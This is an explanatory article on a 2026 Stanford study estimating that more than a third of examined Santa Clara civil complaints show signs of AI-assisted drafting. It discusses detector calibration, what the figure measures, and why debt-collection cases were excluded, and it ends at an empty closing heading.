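# Case types and the exclusion of debt collection in Stanford's 2026 study of AI use in Bay Area lawsuits

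## What did the Stanford study count, and what is "more than a third" a share of?

In November 2026, researchers at Stanford University published a study of AI-assisted writing in American state courts. They collected complaints, the documents that open civil lawsuits, and estimated how many show signs that a language model such as ChatGPT helped draft them. For complaints filed in Santa Clara County, California, in 2026, the estimate was more than a third. News coverage gave the same figure for San Francisco and added that the figure excludes debt-collection cases, in which a lender, a collector or a debt buyer (a company that buys unpaid debts at a discount) sues to recover money owed on credit.

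That condition changes what the percentage is a share of. Understanding the figure precisely requires some court vocabulary.

### Complaints, courts and the people who file

A complaint sets out who is suing whom, what happened, the legal claims that arise from it and what the plaintiff wants, usually money. Some plaintiffs or their lawyers write the whole text. Others tick boxes and fill in blanks on California Judicial Council forms. In an ordinary California civil case, the defendant has 30 days after being served with the complaint to respond, most often with an answer that admits or denies the allegations. Motions, exchanges of evidence and, rarely, a trial come later. A defendant who never responds risks a default judgment, in which the plaintiff wins without a contest.

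In California, all of this happens in a superior court, the trial court in each of the state's 58 counties. Superior courts hear almost all cases under state law, including contract disputes, injury claims, criminal cases, divorces, probate, evictions and small claims. The everyday work of the Los Angeles court includes evictions and debt collection. Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) describes a project there for tenants who face eviction without a lawyer. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt-collection cases in which the same court had granted default judgment.

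Many of the people in these courts have no lawyer. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that state courts nationwide receive about 15 million civil cases a year, and that roughly three-quarters of them involve at least one person who cannot afford a lawyer. That proportion is a poor measure of who writes complaints, because it includes people on either side of a case and only plaintiffs file complaints. For example, an eviction case counts toward the three-quarters if the tenant cannot afford a lawyer, even if the landlord's lawyer wrote the complaint.

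A self-represented or "pro se" litigant is a person who sues or defends without a lawyer. In California that person is nearly always an individual acting on their own behalf, because a corporation generally has to appear through a lawyer in superior court, except in small claims cases. A bank or an incorporated debt buyer therefore files through an attorney, while a worker suing a former employer may file with or without one. *Pro Se Automation* reports that the self-represented share of federal civil filings, excluding prisoners' cases, rose from a historical level of about 11% to 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The federal courts are a separate system with a different mix of cases, so those percentages can't be applied to Santa Clara or San Francisco.

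### The study

*Detection Objection* is a paper from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and its Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab). The researchers summarized it on November 19, 2026 in Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) quotes one of the co-authors, Stanford law professor Dan Ho, on the findings.

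The researchers describe their work as the first attempt to measure AI use in state trial courts, which handle nearly all of the country's cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). Earlier evidence came largely from scandals in which judges caught lawyers citing cases that did not exist. Those incidents showed that some lawyers had used AI carelessly, but not how common AI drafting was among filings that caused no trouble. To measure that, the researchers needed to examine ordinary filings, most of which no judge had complained about.

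The study used complaints from four state courts. Its headline findings concern two counties in the San Francisco Bay Area, Santa Clara County, which contains San Jose and much of Silicon Valley, and the city and county of San Francisco. The Santa Clara figure is not a national estimate, because the country has thousands of trial courts and Silicon Valley is not a typical place to look for AI use.

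The comparison starts in 2022, when the researchers found signs of AI-assisted drafting in almost no complaints. A working method should produce roughly that result, since OpenAI released ChatGPT only on November 30 of that year. The 2026 figure covers only the complaints the researchers had collected before the study appeared in mid-November. If AI use was still rising, a full-year figure might be somewhat higher, though that is an inference from the trend.

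### The numerator and the pool

"More than a third" is the share of all examined complaints that were flagged, and both groups are narrower than they sound.

The study flagged a complaint as showing signs of AI-assisted writing if its text more closely resembled filings that contained AI-invented citations than filings from before ChatGPT. A complaint could be flagged without the plaintiff admitting to using AI or anyone finding an invented citation in it. The flag also doesn't distinguish a complaint written entirely by a chatbot from one that a lawyer drafted and then polished with AI. It is therefore accurate to say that more than a third show signs of AI-assisted writing, but not that AI wrote more than a third.

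The summary gives the finding only as "more than a third", without a decimal or a margin of error. A conventional margin of error would reflect only the chance involved in which complaints were sampled, and the choice of method can matter far more. Stanford HAI reports that one AI-text detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers call their own calibrated estimate conservative.

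The bottom of the fraction is where the published accounts part ways. The main wordings compare as follows.

| Account | Share of what | Where | Debt-collection cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, summary of findings | "examined" complaints | Santa Clara | not mentioned in that sentence |
| Stanford HAI, heading above the findings | "cases" | no county given | not mentioned in the heading |
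| KQED | civil lawsuits filed in 2026 | Santa Clara and San Francisco | left out |
| Focal News | "non-debt" civil lawsuits filed in 2026 | Santa Clara and San Francisco | left out |

The researchers tested complaints. Every ordinary civil lawsuit starts with one, so for most purposes a third of the complaints can be treated as about a third of the lawsuits. The heading's "a third of cases" is less precise because it omits the county and the word "examined".

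In the Stanford sentence, "examined" probably excludes debt collection cases, as KQED's "other than debt collection cases" does explicitly. This inference is fairly safe because KQED links its sentence to the Stanford post, and Cedar News' *More people use AI in court filings, new research from Stanford shows* (2026) attributes the exclusion to the researchers. Cedar News is weak support, though, because its item is a short repost that opens with "this doesn't include debt collection cases" and never explains what "this" refers to. Focal News adds little independent support because its article closely follows KQED's. Its phrase "non-debt" is also too broad, since many lawsuits concern a debt in the everyday sense, such as a loan dispute between business partners, without being debt collection cases.

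### Which county does the figure belong to?

For Santa Clara the attribution is secure, because the researchers themselves give "more than a third" for that county. Other reported numbers fit it. According to Focal News, the researchers flagged 72% of self-represented plaintiffs' complaints in Santa Clara in 2026 and about one-third of those that attorneys filed. Any mixture of the two groups must then come out above a third. Suppose the percentages share the same pool and self-represented plaintiffs filed a fraction *w* of it. The overall share is

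0.72 × *w* + 0.33 × (1 − *w*).

If *w* is 10%, the overall share is about 37%; at 20% it is about 41%, and at 30% about 45%. These figures are illustrations, not results from the study. They show that "more than a third" overall is compatible with a very high rate among people without lawyers, as long as they file a minority of the complaints.

San Francisco's share is less clear, because KQED gives one share for the two counties together. The share could exceed a third in each county, or only when the complaints from both are combined. With equal numbers of complaints from each county, for example, hypothetical shares of 42% in Santa Clara and 28% in San Francisco would average 35%, and "more than a third of the lawsuits in Santa Clara and San Francisco" would still be true. It is therefore safer to cite the headline figure for Santa Clara alone and to treat the two-county figure as a combined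 share.

### What the figure leaves out

Debt-collection complaints are the largest omission that the news accounts mention. The figure covers only complaints, which plaintiffs file to start a lawsuit, so it also excludes defendants' answers and the motions, briefs and declarations that both sides file as a case goes on. A tenant or borrower who used a chatbot to write an answer would not be counted.

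The headline figure measures AI drafting in complaints, which leave relatively little room for invented citations, the main public worry about AI in court. Complaints consist mostly of alleged facts and the legal claims built on them, and many cite few precedents or none. Lawyers do most of their citing of past cases in motions and briefs. Stanford HAI introduces the study with examples involving lawyers, district attorneys and judges, but district attorneys mainly prosecute crimes, and judges write rulings. The figure doesn't measure how often citations are invented, or whether AI use is more or less common in the later filings where invented citations usually turn up.

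Whole categories of case fall outside the word "complaint" as well, if the researchers used it in its ordinary California sense:

- Small claims cases start with a short court form called a plaintiff's claim. Lawyers generally may not represent anyone at the hearing, so this is a part of the court where nearly everybody is self-represented.
- Divorce and most other family cases start with a petition.
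- Probate cases, which deal with wills, estates and guardianships, also start with a petition.

A California landlord starts an eviction by filing a complaint, often on a printed form, so the study's sample could include evictions. The word "complaint" alone does not establish whether it did. Including them would affect how to interpret the "more than a third" figure, because evictions are numerous and a form with ticked boxes contains little prose for an AI-text detector to score.

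A share also doesn't measure volume. The title of the Stanford post raises the possibility that AI is "flooding" the courts, which would require the number of lawsuits to grow. More than a third of complaints could show signs of AI even if plaintiffs filed no more of them than before, because people who would have sued anyway could now use AI to draft them. The national count did rise, from 11.3 million civil cases in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, according to National Center for State Courts data in Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. (That is lower than the 15 million above, so the two counts may define a civil case differently.) Diane Robinson, a researcher at the Center, told Law360 that court administrators do not know for certain whether generative AI is behind the increase. Contract disputes drove it, and suits over unpaid credit are largely contract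 disputes, so some of the growth may have come from the cases that the Stanford figure excludes.

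## How did the researchers decide that a complaint showed signs of AI?

The researchers scored complaints with AI-text detectors, which measure how closely a text resembles a language model's output. They then corrected the scores using court filings whose origin they already knew. The correction matters at least as much as the detector, because uncorrected scores led to very different answers about the same complaints.

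### How a detector scores a document

In *SnapJudge*, a study of AI detection in mathematical papers, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) describe two ways that detectors score text. Some detectors use a language model to measure how predictable each word is. Language models favor likely words, so very predictable text gets a high AI score. Other detectors are classifiers, which are models trained to tell human and AI writing apart using passages whose origin is known. A classifier can use any pattern that separates the two groups, such as punctuation, sentence length or pet phrases, and even its developers may not know which patterns it uses.

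AI text detectors usually process long documents in pieces. The detector built by Huang and colleagues splits a passage into overlapping windows of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). It estimates the probability that AI wrote each window, then averages those probabilities to get one score.

Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which a text counts as AI-written. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human writing. A common way to set it is to score a large collection of text known to be human-written, such as text that predates ChatGPT, and pick a threshold that only a small fraction of it exceeds. That fraction is the false-positive rate, and the share of AI text that scores above the threshold is the detection rate.

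The Stanford researchers name two classifiers for detecting AI text, Pangram and EditLens. Pangram is a commercial product, and EditLens is an open-source model that estimates how heavily AI has edited a text. According to Huang and colleagues, the current Pangram 4 catches more than 99% of AI text in its developers' own tests and wrongly flags about 4 human texts in 100,000. But Stanford HAI reports that the two detectors either failed to detect AI in court filings automatically or needed extensive tuning first.

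### Why legal prose is hard to score

Part of the explanation is that legal writing leaves authors fewer choices. In ordinary prose, most ideas can be worded in many ways, and a language model's typical wording helps identify it. Legal writing has a narrower vocabulary and a lot of boilerplate, standard wording that lawyers reuse across documents. Many California complaints, for example, contain a paragraph saying that the plaintiff does not yet know the real names of defendants "Does 1 through 50". That paragraph reads much the same whether a lawyer copied it from an old file or a chatbot produced it, so it provides almost no evidence of who wrote it. Template-based debt-collection complaints are probably an extreme case.

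Boilerplate can also mislead a detector that relies on predictability. A language model can easily predict a phrase that appears in thousands of court documents, even if a person typed it in 2015. Boilerplate could therefore cause false alarms as well as missed AI filings, though this is an inference from how such detectors work.

The researchers also suspect that commercial detectors were trained on little or no legal writing. A classifier trained mostly on essays and news articles may behave unpredictably on unfamiliar kinds of text. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of detectors on Kazakh, found that one widely downloaded detector flagged 81.4% of the human-written passages and tended to give human text higher AI scores than machine text. Legal English is much closer than Kazakh to the text detectors are usually trained on, so this result illustrates a possible failure without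 indicating how common it is in legal writing.

Pangram says on its page *AI detection for legal professionals* that its product is tuned to reduce false positives from boilerplate, statutory language and passages full of citations. That claim doesn't necessarily contradict the Stanford finding. A developer can reduce false positives by making a detector less likely to flag legal text, but the detector may then miss more AI-assisted filings.

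### How one detector produced both 10% and 98%

Stanford HAI reports the range of 10% to 98% for the Santa Clara complaints without naming the detector or the settings, so readers can't tell from its account which choice affected the results most.

The threshold is an obvious candidate. Huang and colleagues measured its effect on another specialized kind of writing, mathematical proofs. With its standard labels, Pangram 4 detected 36% of the proofs that leading AI models had written. When the researchers moved the threshold so that the detector flagged 0.1% of human passages, it detected 88% of the same proofs. The detector had already been picking up a difference between human and AI proofs, but its standard threshold was poorly set for mathematics.

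The result could also depend on whether researchers count texts that Pangram labels "mixed" as AI. How software extracts the text from a document matters too. When Huang and colleagues used image-recognition software to extract the text of the proofs from page images, Pangram 4's detection rate fell to 25%. Some court filings are scans, so they could have a similar problem, although mathematical symbols are much harder to recover than legal prose.

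Some settings are inaccurate, and testing them on filings of known origin can show how inaccurate they are. The spread in results therefore doesn't mean that the true share of AI-assisted complaints could be anywhere between 10% and 98%.

### PhantomDocket: filings of known origin

Researchers can use filings from before ChatGPT's release as examples of human writing. Filings that AI certainly helped to write are harder to find, because people rarely say that a chatbot drafted their lawsuit. The Stanford researchers used invented citations as evidence of AI use. Language models are known to cite plausible-sounding cases that never existed, which differs from a mistake a careful person might make, such as getting a page number wrong.

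They found these filings through a database run by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, a French business school. Robert (2026) describes how it works in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Charlotin started it in April 2025, after noticing how little data existed on AI "hallucinations", the false statements that language models produce. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. The database tracks court decisions, so a filing with invented citations appears only if a judge notices the problem and writes about it.

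Charlotin's database held more than 1,200 cases in April 2026, about 800 of them from American courts, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). By late November it held 2,334.

The Stanford team combined material from this database with a set of comparison filings, or controls, to create PhantomDocket. Focal News puts the number of filings with fake citations at nearly 1,000, well below Charlotin's total. The difference may be because his database covers dozens of countries, or because the researchers started from an earlier version or couldn't obtain some of the documents. Stanford HAI describes the controls only as carefully crafted, so it is unclear how closely they match the AI filings in document type, court and author, which is important.

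### ScoreMix: from scores to a share

The researchers used a method called ScoreMix to estimate from detector scores how common AI-assisted filings are. Stanford HAI says the method compares filings that contain hallucinations with filings from before ChatGPT, but it doesn't give a formula. The example below illustrates the general idea behind this kind of correction using invented numbers, not the paper's formula or data.

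Suppose a detector has some threshold, and researchers find that:

- 2% of old filings, from before ChatGPT, score above it;
- 80% of known AI filings score above it;
- 30% of new filings, whose origin is unknown, score above it.

The 30% is not yet an estimate of AI use. It includes some human filings that the detector wrongly flagged, and it leaves out AI filings that the detector missed. If *p* is the true share of AI-assisted filings among the new ones, and the new filings behave like the two reference groups, then

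0.80 × *p* + 0.02 × (1 − *p*) = 0.30.

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (0.30 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) ≈ 0.36.

The estimate is about 36%, higher than the raw 30%, because in this example the AI filings the detector misses outnumber the human filings it wrongly flags. Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic to estimate how many people have a disease when the test for it is imperfect.

The correction also makes the estimate depend much less on the threshold. In the next table, the true share stays at 36% while the detector's strictness varies. These numbers are also invented.

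| Threshold | Old filings above it | Known AI filings above it | New filings above it | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0% | 40% | 14% | 36% |
| Middle | 2% | 80% | 30% | 36% |
| Loose | 20% | 95% | 47% | 36% |

The raw share more than triples from the strict threshold to the loose one, while the corrected estimate stays about the same. The same reasoning helps explain the 98% result. If 36% of complaints really involved AI, a detector that flagged 98% of them would flag about 97% of the human-written complaints, even if it detected every AI one. Running it on old filings would reveal these false positives. A detector that flagged 10% of complaints with no false positives would detect only 28% of the AI ones.

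Calibration can't produce a precise estimate if the detector barely separates old filings from known AI filings. Suppose 60% of old filings and 70% of known AI filings score above the threshold. The denominator is then only 0.10, so an error of one percentage point in the share of new filings above the threshold moves the final estimate by ten points. In the original example, the same error moves it by about 1.3 points.

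The name ScoreMix suggests, but does not confirm, that the researchers use the whole range of scores rather than a single threshold. Such a method would treat the new filings as a mixture of two groups, one that scores like the old filings and one that scores like the known AI filings, and find the proportions that best reproduce the scores. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) describes a precedent, a 2024 study of scientific writing that directly estimated the AI-modified fraction of a whole collection of text. For reviews of AI conference papers soon after ChatGPT's release, it estimated 6.5% to 16.9%.

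Many studies don't make corrections like these. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compares several attempts to measure AI text online. Two of them, including one by the Pew Research Center, correct for neither false positives nor missed AI text, and another corrects only for false positives. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of courts, also sets its threshold using federal complaints from before generative AI. Stanford's study adds a large set of real court filings that AI almost certainly helped write.

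### Which way could the estimate be wrong?

The correction assumes that AI-assisted complaints from 2026 score like the known AI filings and that human-written ones score like the old filings, but neither assumption can be exactly right.

The known AI filings come from people who submitted citations without checking them. They probably edited the rest of the text lightly too, so it should show many signs of AI. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for a first draft and then rewrites most of it leaves fewer signs. In the illustration, suppose that only 50% of ordinary AI-assisted complaints score above the threshold, rather than the 80% measured on the known AI filings. The true share would then be 0.28 / 0.48, or about 58%, and the method's estimate of 36% would be much too low.

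Editing can also make AI text harder to detect. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, which criticizes the use of detectors in an earlier court study, cites research in which paraphrasing AI text cut detection accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. It also cites evidence that detectors do worse on documents that mix human and machine writing. A complaint that combines a plaintiff's own account of events with a chatbot's legal claims would be one such document.

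The researchers' method may miss more complaints drafted with newer language models. The number of hallucination cases in Charlotin's database fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth quarter by late November. Robert reports that Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. If he is right, filings with invented citations come disproportionately from older or weaker models, and a complaint drafted with a newer one may resemble them less. According to KQED, the Stanford researchers expect detection to get harder as developers train models to imitate human style.

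These are good reasons to call the estimate conservative, as the researchers do, meaning the true share is more likely to be higher than lower. Stanford HAI doesn't explain why it uses the word, so the connection to careless users and light editing is an inference. Whether the estimate is conservative also depends on what counts as AI use. Someone who used a chatbot only to fix grammar might leave no detectable trace, and few readers would count that complaint in the same way as one a chatbot wrote from scratch.

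The type of document is a murkier problem. Invented citations turn up mainly in briefs and motions. Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, an earlier look at the lawyers in Charlotin's database, refers to the documents as "AI-tainted briefs". PhantomDocket's AI filings may therefore be mostly briefs, while the headline figure concerns complaints. The mismatch could push the estimate either way:

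- If complaints contain more boilerplate and plain facts than briefs do, AI-assisted complaints will score lower than AI-assisted briefs. The method will then miss more of them than it allows for, and the estimate will be too low.
- If briefs contain more quotations from real judges and statutes, AI-assisted briefs could score lower than AI-assisted complaints. The method will then correct for more misses than actually occur, and the estimate will be too high.
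- If the old comparison filings are also briefs, the false-positive rate may be wrong for complaints. Suppose that 10% of human-written complaints score above the threshold in the illustration, rather than 2%. The true share would be 0.20 / 0.70, or about 29%, and 36% would be too high.

The near-zero result for 2022 is the best evidence that the method didn't mistake complaint boilerplate for AI writing, because a method that did would have flagged many complaints that year. This evidence is weaker if the researchers also used the 2022 complaints to define human writing when they calibrated the method, since the calibration would then partly explain the low result.

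Finding few false positives in 2022 would not rule out more in later years, for example if the mix of people filing changed. Georgetown Law points to research showing that detectors disproportionately flag the writing of non-native English speakers, and argues that this matters for people without lawyers. Suppose that self-represented litigants filed 20% of complaints in 2022, and that the method wrongly flagged 2% of all complaints that year. If all those errors were in self-represented litigants' complaints, the method wrongly flagged 10% of them. At that rate, doubling their share of filings to 40% would raise the overall false-positive rate from 2% to 4%, which could not account for a rise from near zero to more than a third.

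A change in human writing would be harder to detect. People who read a lot of AI text may pick up its phrasing, and researchers can't use pre-ChatGPT filings to measure how often that happens. Templates can also be misleading. If a law firm used AI once to rewrite its standard complaint and then reused the wording a hundred times, all hundred complaints could show signs of AI. They would contain AI-assisted text, but a reader might wrongly assume that lawyers had used AI separately for each one.

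The detector's misses on edited text and text from newer models seem more serious than its false alarms, mostly because the 2022 result limits how common false alarms can be. Still, the briefs problem means that "conservative" may not be the right description. Comparing the detector's scores on AI-assisted complaints with its scores on AI-assisted briefs would help show whether it is.

### What flagging means for a single complaint

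The detector can support a good estimate for a large group of complaints and still be a poor basis for judging any one of them. In the illustration, 360 of 1,000 new complaints are AI-assisted. The detector flags 288 of those and misses 72, and it wrongly flags about 13 of the 640 human-written complaints. The corrected total is right, but the calculation doesn't show which complaints were wrongly flagged or missed. Georgetown Law's description of detector results as "a limited signal, not a verdict" applies here, and a judge who wanted to penalize someone for undisclosed AI use would need other evidence.

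Flagging also shows little about what the AI did. *A Berkeley professor wrote about students cutting corners* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a detector flagged a mathematics professor's op-ed about falling standards as partly AI-assisted. The professor said she had used AI only to edit. If so, the detector correctly flagged AI involvement, but it would be a mistake to conclude that a chatbot had come up with her argument.

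PhantomDocket makes it easy to confuse AI use with poor quality, because all its AI filings contain serious errors, which is how the researchers knew that AI had been involved. A flagged complaint resembles those filings in the features that a detector measures, but it doesn't necessarily contain invented citations.

Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford HAI who did not work on the study, warned against judging a document's quality by its author's use of AI, Focal News reports. Dan Ho, the study's co-author, said that AI could improve complaints from people who otherwise have little access to legal knowledge, but he also worries about arguments that cite only real cases and still don't deserve a court's trust. Measuring either effect would require reading the complaints or following the cases to their outcomes. Pfefferkorn suggested that future research look at outcomes, since people who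 draft with AI may find that it doesn't help them win.

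## What is a debt-collection case, and why was it set apart?

California courts classify most lawsuits over unpaid consumer credit as "collections cases". The California Rules of Court's *Rule 3.740. Collections cases* (2026) defines a collections case as a lawsuit to recover a definite sum of no more than $35,000, not counting interest and attorney fees, owed for property, services or money obtained on credit.

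A lawsuit over unpaid credit doesn't count as a collections case if the plaintiff also seeks tort damages (compensation for a wrong such as fraud or negligence), punitive damages, or the return of land or belongings. It is also excluded if the plaintiff seeks a prejudgment writ of attachment, a court order that ties up the defendant's assets before the case is decided.

Here is how the definition would apply to some typical disputes. The examples are illustrations, not cases from the study.

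| Lawsuit | Collections case? |
|---|---|
| A bank sues over an $8,000 credit card balance | Yes |
| A debt buyer sues over a $40,000 credit card balance | No, the sum is too large |
| A lender sues to take back a car and recover missed payments | No, it wants the car |
| A landlord sues to evict a tenant who owes rent | No, it wants the property |
| A woman sues a friend who never repaid a $20,000 loan | Probably yes |

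The last example shows that the category depends on the debt, not on who is suing. The woman's lawsuit seems to fit the rule, though most people wouldn't call her a debt collector. The $40,000 lawsuit is debt collection in the everyday sense, but it doesn't fit the rule. So the terms "collections case" and "debt-collection case" overlap heavily but don't mean the same thing.

### The box on the cover sheet

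Plaintiffs sort the cases themselves. Anyone who files an ordinary civil complaint in California also fills in a cover sheet, form CM-010, and a plaintiff whose lawsuit meets the definition must tick the box for a rule 3.740 collections case. The current version, the Judicial Council of California's *Civil Case Cover Sheet* (2026), took effect on July 1, partway through the year behind the headline figure. (The Judicial Council makes policy for the state's courts.)

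According to the form's instructions, which the legal website Justia reproduces, ticking the box exempts the case from the general deadlines for serving a complaint and from the court's usual case management, unless the defendant responds. The plaintiff gets 180 days to serve the defendant instead of 60. If the defendant doesn't respond, the plaintiff has until 360 days after filing to obtain a default judgment. These advantages give professional collectors good reason to tick the box, so they probably do so fairly reliably.

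The dollar limit for collections cases complicates comparisons between years. It was $25,000 from 2007, when the category began, until the end of 2025. But the legislature raised the limit for "limited" civil cases, the courts' track for smaller claims, to $35,000 starting in January 2024. For the next two years, a lawsuit over a $30,000 credit card debt was a limited case but not a collections case.

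In the Judicial Council of California's *Civil Practice and Procedure* (2025), an advisory committee proposed closing that gap. The committee worried that people would not realize the two limits differed and would make mistakes on the cover sheet. It also noted that $25,000 in 2007 was worth about $38,000 in 2025, so the higher limit roughly restored the original limit's value. The new limit took effect on January 1, 2026.

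### How did the study identify these cases?

It isn't clear whether the Stanford researchers used this box. Stanford HAI's explanation of the method doesn't mention debt collection, and KQED's phrase "other than debt collection cases" doesn't show how the researchers identified those cases.

The box would be the easiest test because court records already contain the case type, so nobody would have to read the complaints. But it would leave some debt lawsuits among the cases examined, such as those over more than $35,000. Older versions of the cover sheet had a separate box for "other collections", so the result would also depend on whether the researchers removed those cases.

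If the researchers relied on the rule 3.740 box alone, debt lawsuits for between $25,000 and $35,000 were in the examined pool in 2025 but dropped out at the start of 2026. If the detector rarely flags such complaints, their removal would have slightly raised the 2026 share of flagged complaints without any change in how people draft them. The effect is probably small compared with the share's rise from near zero to more than a third, but it would matter for a close comparison of 2025 and 2026.

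Another approach is to search for the names of known banks, collectors and debt buyers. That would catch large debts but miss small creditors, and it could remove a bank's other lawsuits, such as a fraud claim against a former employee. The researchers could also have searched the complaints for terms such as "charge-off", but that would find debt buyers' lawsuits more easily than a dentist's lawsuit over an unpaid bill.

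Court labels seem accurate enough to identify debt-collection cases, at least in Los Angeles. Worledge and colleagues sampled 200 cases that the court's filing system listed as lawsuits by debt buyers and found that original lenders had filed only two of them. Those two were still debt-collection cases, so the errors wouldn't have affected an exclusion of the whole category.

### Who files these cases, and how many are there?

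A typical case starts when a borrower stops paying a credit card bill. After some months the lender writes the account off as a loss, called a charge-off, but the borrower still owes the money. The lender can sue, hire a collector, or sell the account at a discount to a debt buyer, who may sue or sell it again. The borrower may therefore be sued by a company they have never heard of.

Engstrom and Engstrom (2024) call debt collection the "modal case", or most common type, in American law. Creditors and collectors sued almost a quarter of a million people in California in 2018, and Worledge and colleagues report that filings have been rising across the state.

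Coverage of the study does not make clear how many of these cases there are in Santa Clara and San Francisco. For comparison, creditors in San Diego filed more than 32,000 collections lawsuits for under $35,000 in 2025, while the court received 18,784 other civil lawsuits, according to LexisNexis' *San Diego Superior Court Sees Major Surge in Collection Lawsuits*. Collections therefore made up about 63% of the total. San Diego may not resemble the Bay Area, where incomes are higher, but the category is large enough for its exclusion to matter.

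The San Diego count rose by more than 65% from 2023 to 2025. Some of that growth may come from a change in which cases were counted. LexisNexis counts only limited cases, and a $30,000 lawsuit didn't qualify as one until 2024. This change seems unlikely to explain most of the increase, since many consumer debts are far below the old $25,000 limit.

Worledge and colleagues cite research finding that defendants respond in only 6% of debt-collection cases in Los Angeles. The other 94% do not necessarily end in default judgment, because a plaintiff may drop the case or settle with the borrower out of court. Still, staff at the Los Angeles court manually review up to 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases each year.

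Some defendants may not respond because they never learn of the lawsuit. Collectors have 180 days to serve a complaint, and the advisory committee that proposed the higher limit was concerned that the longer collectors wait, the more likely the defendant is to have moved. The committee wanted to remove the extra time, but the California Rules of Court still allow it.

### Why do the complaints look alike?

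Debt collectors file the same kind of lawsuit again and again. A law firm that sues on thousands of credit card accounts can keep one complaint template and have software fill in the borrower's name, account number, dates and balance.

The law also standardizes the content when the plaintiff is a debt buyer. California's Fair Debt Buying Practices Act lists facts that such a complaint must contain. The ones that Worledge and colleagues checked include:

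- the balance when the lender charged off the debt;
- the date of the last payment;
- the borrower's name and last known address, as the lender recorded them;
- the name and address of every company that bought the debt after the charge-off.

The complaint must also come with a copy of the contract or an account statement that shows the borrower agreed to the debt. These requirements exist because a debt buyer never dealt with the borrower and may have little paperwork. They also lead debt buyers with different lawyers to file complaints that cover the same points, often in much the same words. The Act doesn't govern a bank that sues on its own accounts, but a bank's lawyers can still use a template.

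In an invented example, a debt-collection complaint might say, "Defendant made the last payment on the account on March 3, 2023. The balance at charge-off was $4,812.77." The date and balance come from a database, and the firm could use the same wording in every complaint it files.

### Why might the researchers have left them out?

The published accounts do not make clear why the researchers excluded debt-collection cases. The reasons below are inferences that could justify the choice but may not be the researchers' own.

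Perhaps the best reason to exclude debt-collection cases is that a thousand near-identical complaints contain much less information than a thousand separately written ones. Suppose five law firms each file 200 debt complaints, and each firm uses one template. If the detector flags one of a firm's complaints, it will probably flag the other 199. The researchers would learn about only five drafting decisions from 1,000 documents.

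Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this problem. If *n* documents come in groups of *m*, the number of independent documents that would be equally informative is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*),

where *ρ* measures how alike the results are within a group. It is 0 if two complaints from one firm are no more alike than complaints from different firms, and 1 if they always get the same result. With 1,000 complaints in groups of 200, a *ρ* of 1 gives an effective sample of 5. Even a *ρ* of 0.5 gives only about 10.

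Results from a sample like that can also change suddenly. If one of the five firms had a chatbot rewrite its template at New Year, the flagged share of debt complaints could jump from zero to 20%.

If a detector wrongly flags a firm's template as AI-written, it repeats the error every time the firm files a complaint from that template, whereas wrongly flagging a complaint written from scratch produces only one error. A firm could cause the repeated error without using AI if it reworded its template by hand and the new version happened to score higher on the detector.

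However, these problems matter more for some questions than for others. 200 copies of a template shouldn't count as 200 people in an estimate of how many lawyers and litigants have started drafting with AI. But each copy is a separate complaint when measuring how many of the complaints that reach a court contain AI-assisted text. The headline figure is a share of complaints, so repetition doesn't fully justify the exclusion. The researchers could also have kept the debt cases and counted each template once, or reported them separately.

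Another possible reason is that a template filled in from a database is nearly all boilerplate, which gives a detector little evidence of AI use. Attachments could add to the problem. If software extracted their text along with the complaint, the detector could score credit card statements too. The Los Angeles case files averaged about 55 pages, including the complaint, the request for default judgment and often sworn declarations with business records, and some were scanned images.

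The study's calibration may not suit debt complaints either. PhantomDocket's examples of AI writing are filings in which judges noticed invented citations. A routine debt complaint rarely needs to cite past cases, and usually no opponent reads it closely enough to object. PhantomDocket therefore probably contains few debt complaints, if any. Without examples of AI-assisted debt complaints, the researchers would have had to assume that they resemble careless briefs.

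The exclusion may also have been practical. If debt cases are as common in the Bay Area as in San Diego, they would have made up most of a random sample, leaving fewer of the employment, injury and business disputes in which people write at length. Researchers with a limited budget for obtaining documents might reasonably skip debt cases.

### The case for including them

Removing the most common type of lawsuit makes the figure a poor guide to what courts receive overall. This is especially a problem for answering the question in Stanford HAI's title, whether AI is flooding the courts. LexisNexis attributes almost all of San Diego's recent growth in civil lawsuits to collections, while other lawsuits there fell slightly, from 19,046 in 2024 to 18,784 in 2025. If the Bay Area has followed the same pattern, the study excluded the fastest-growing part of the caseload.

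Careless drafting would also be least likely to be noticed in debt cases. Because so few defendants respond, the court's own review is the main check on the plaintiff's papers, and Worledge and colleagues estimate that the Los Angeles court's attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each case. In their audit of default judgments, 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, such as a debt too old to sue on. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the plaintiff should have had to correct before getting a judgment.

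The audit shows that mistakes get through when nobody contests a case. It doesn't suggest that AI caused any of these errors, and the cases date from 2023 and 2024. If AI began adding more errors, court decisions like those in Charlotin's database would be a poor way to detect them.

The exclusion may also be inconsistent, because debt collectors aren't the only plaintiffs who file in bulk. Some landlords' lawyers file many similar evictions, and some California law firms specialize in lawsuits over defective cars or over businesses that lack wheelchair access. If repetition is a reason to remove debt cases, it is also a reason to remove these, at least to some degree. A rule that counted each template once would treat all these cases alike.

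### Are debt collectors using AI?

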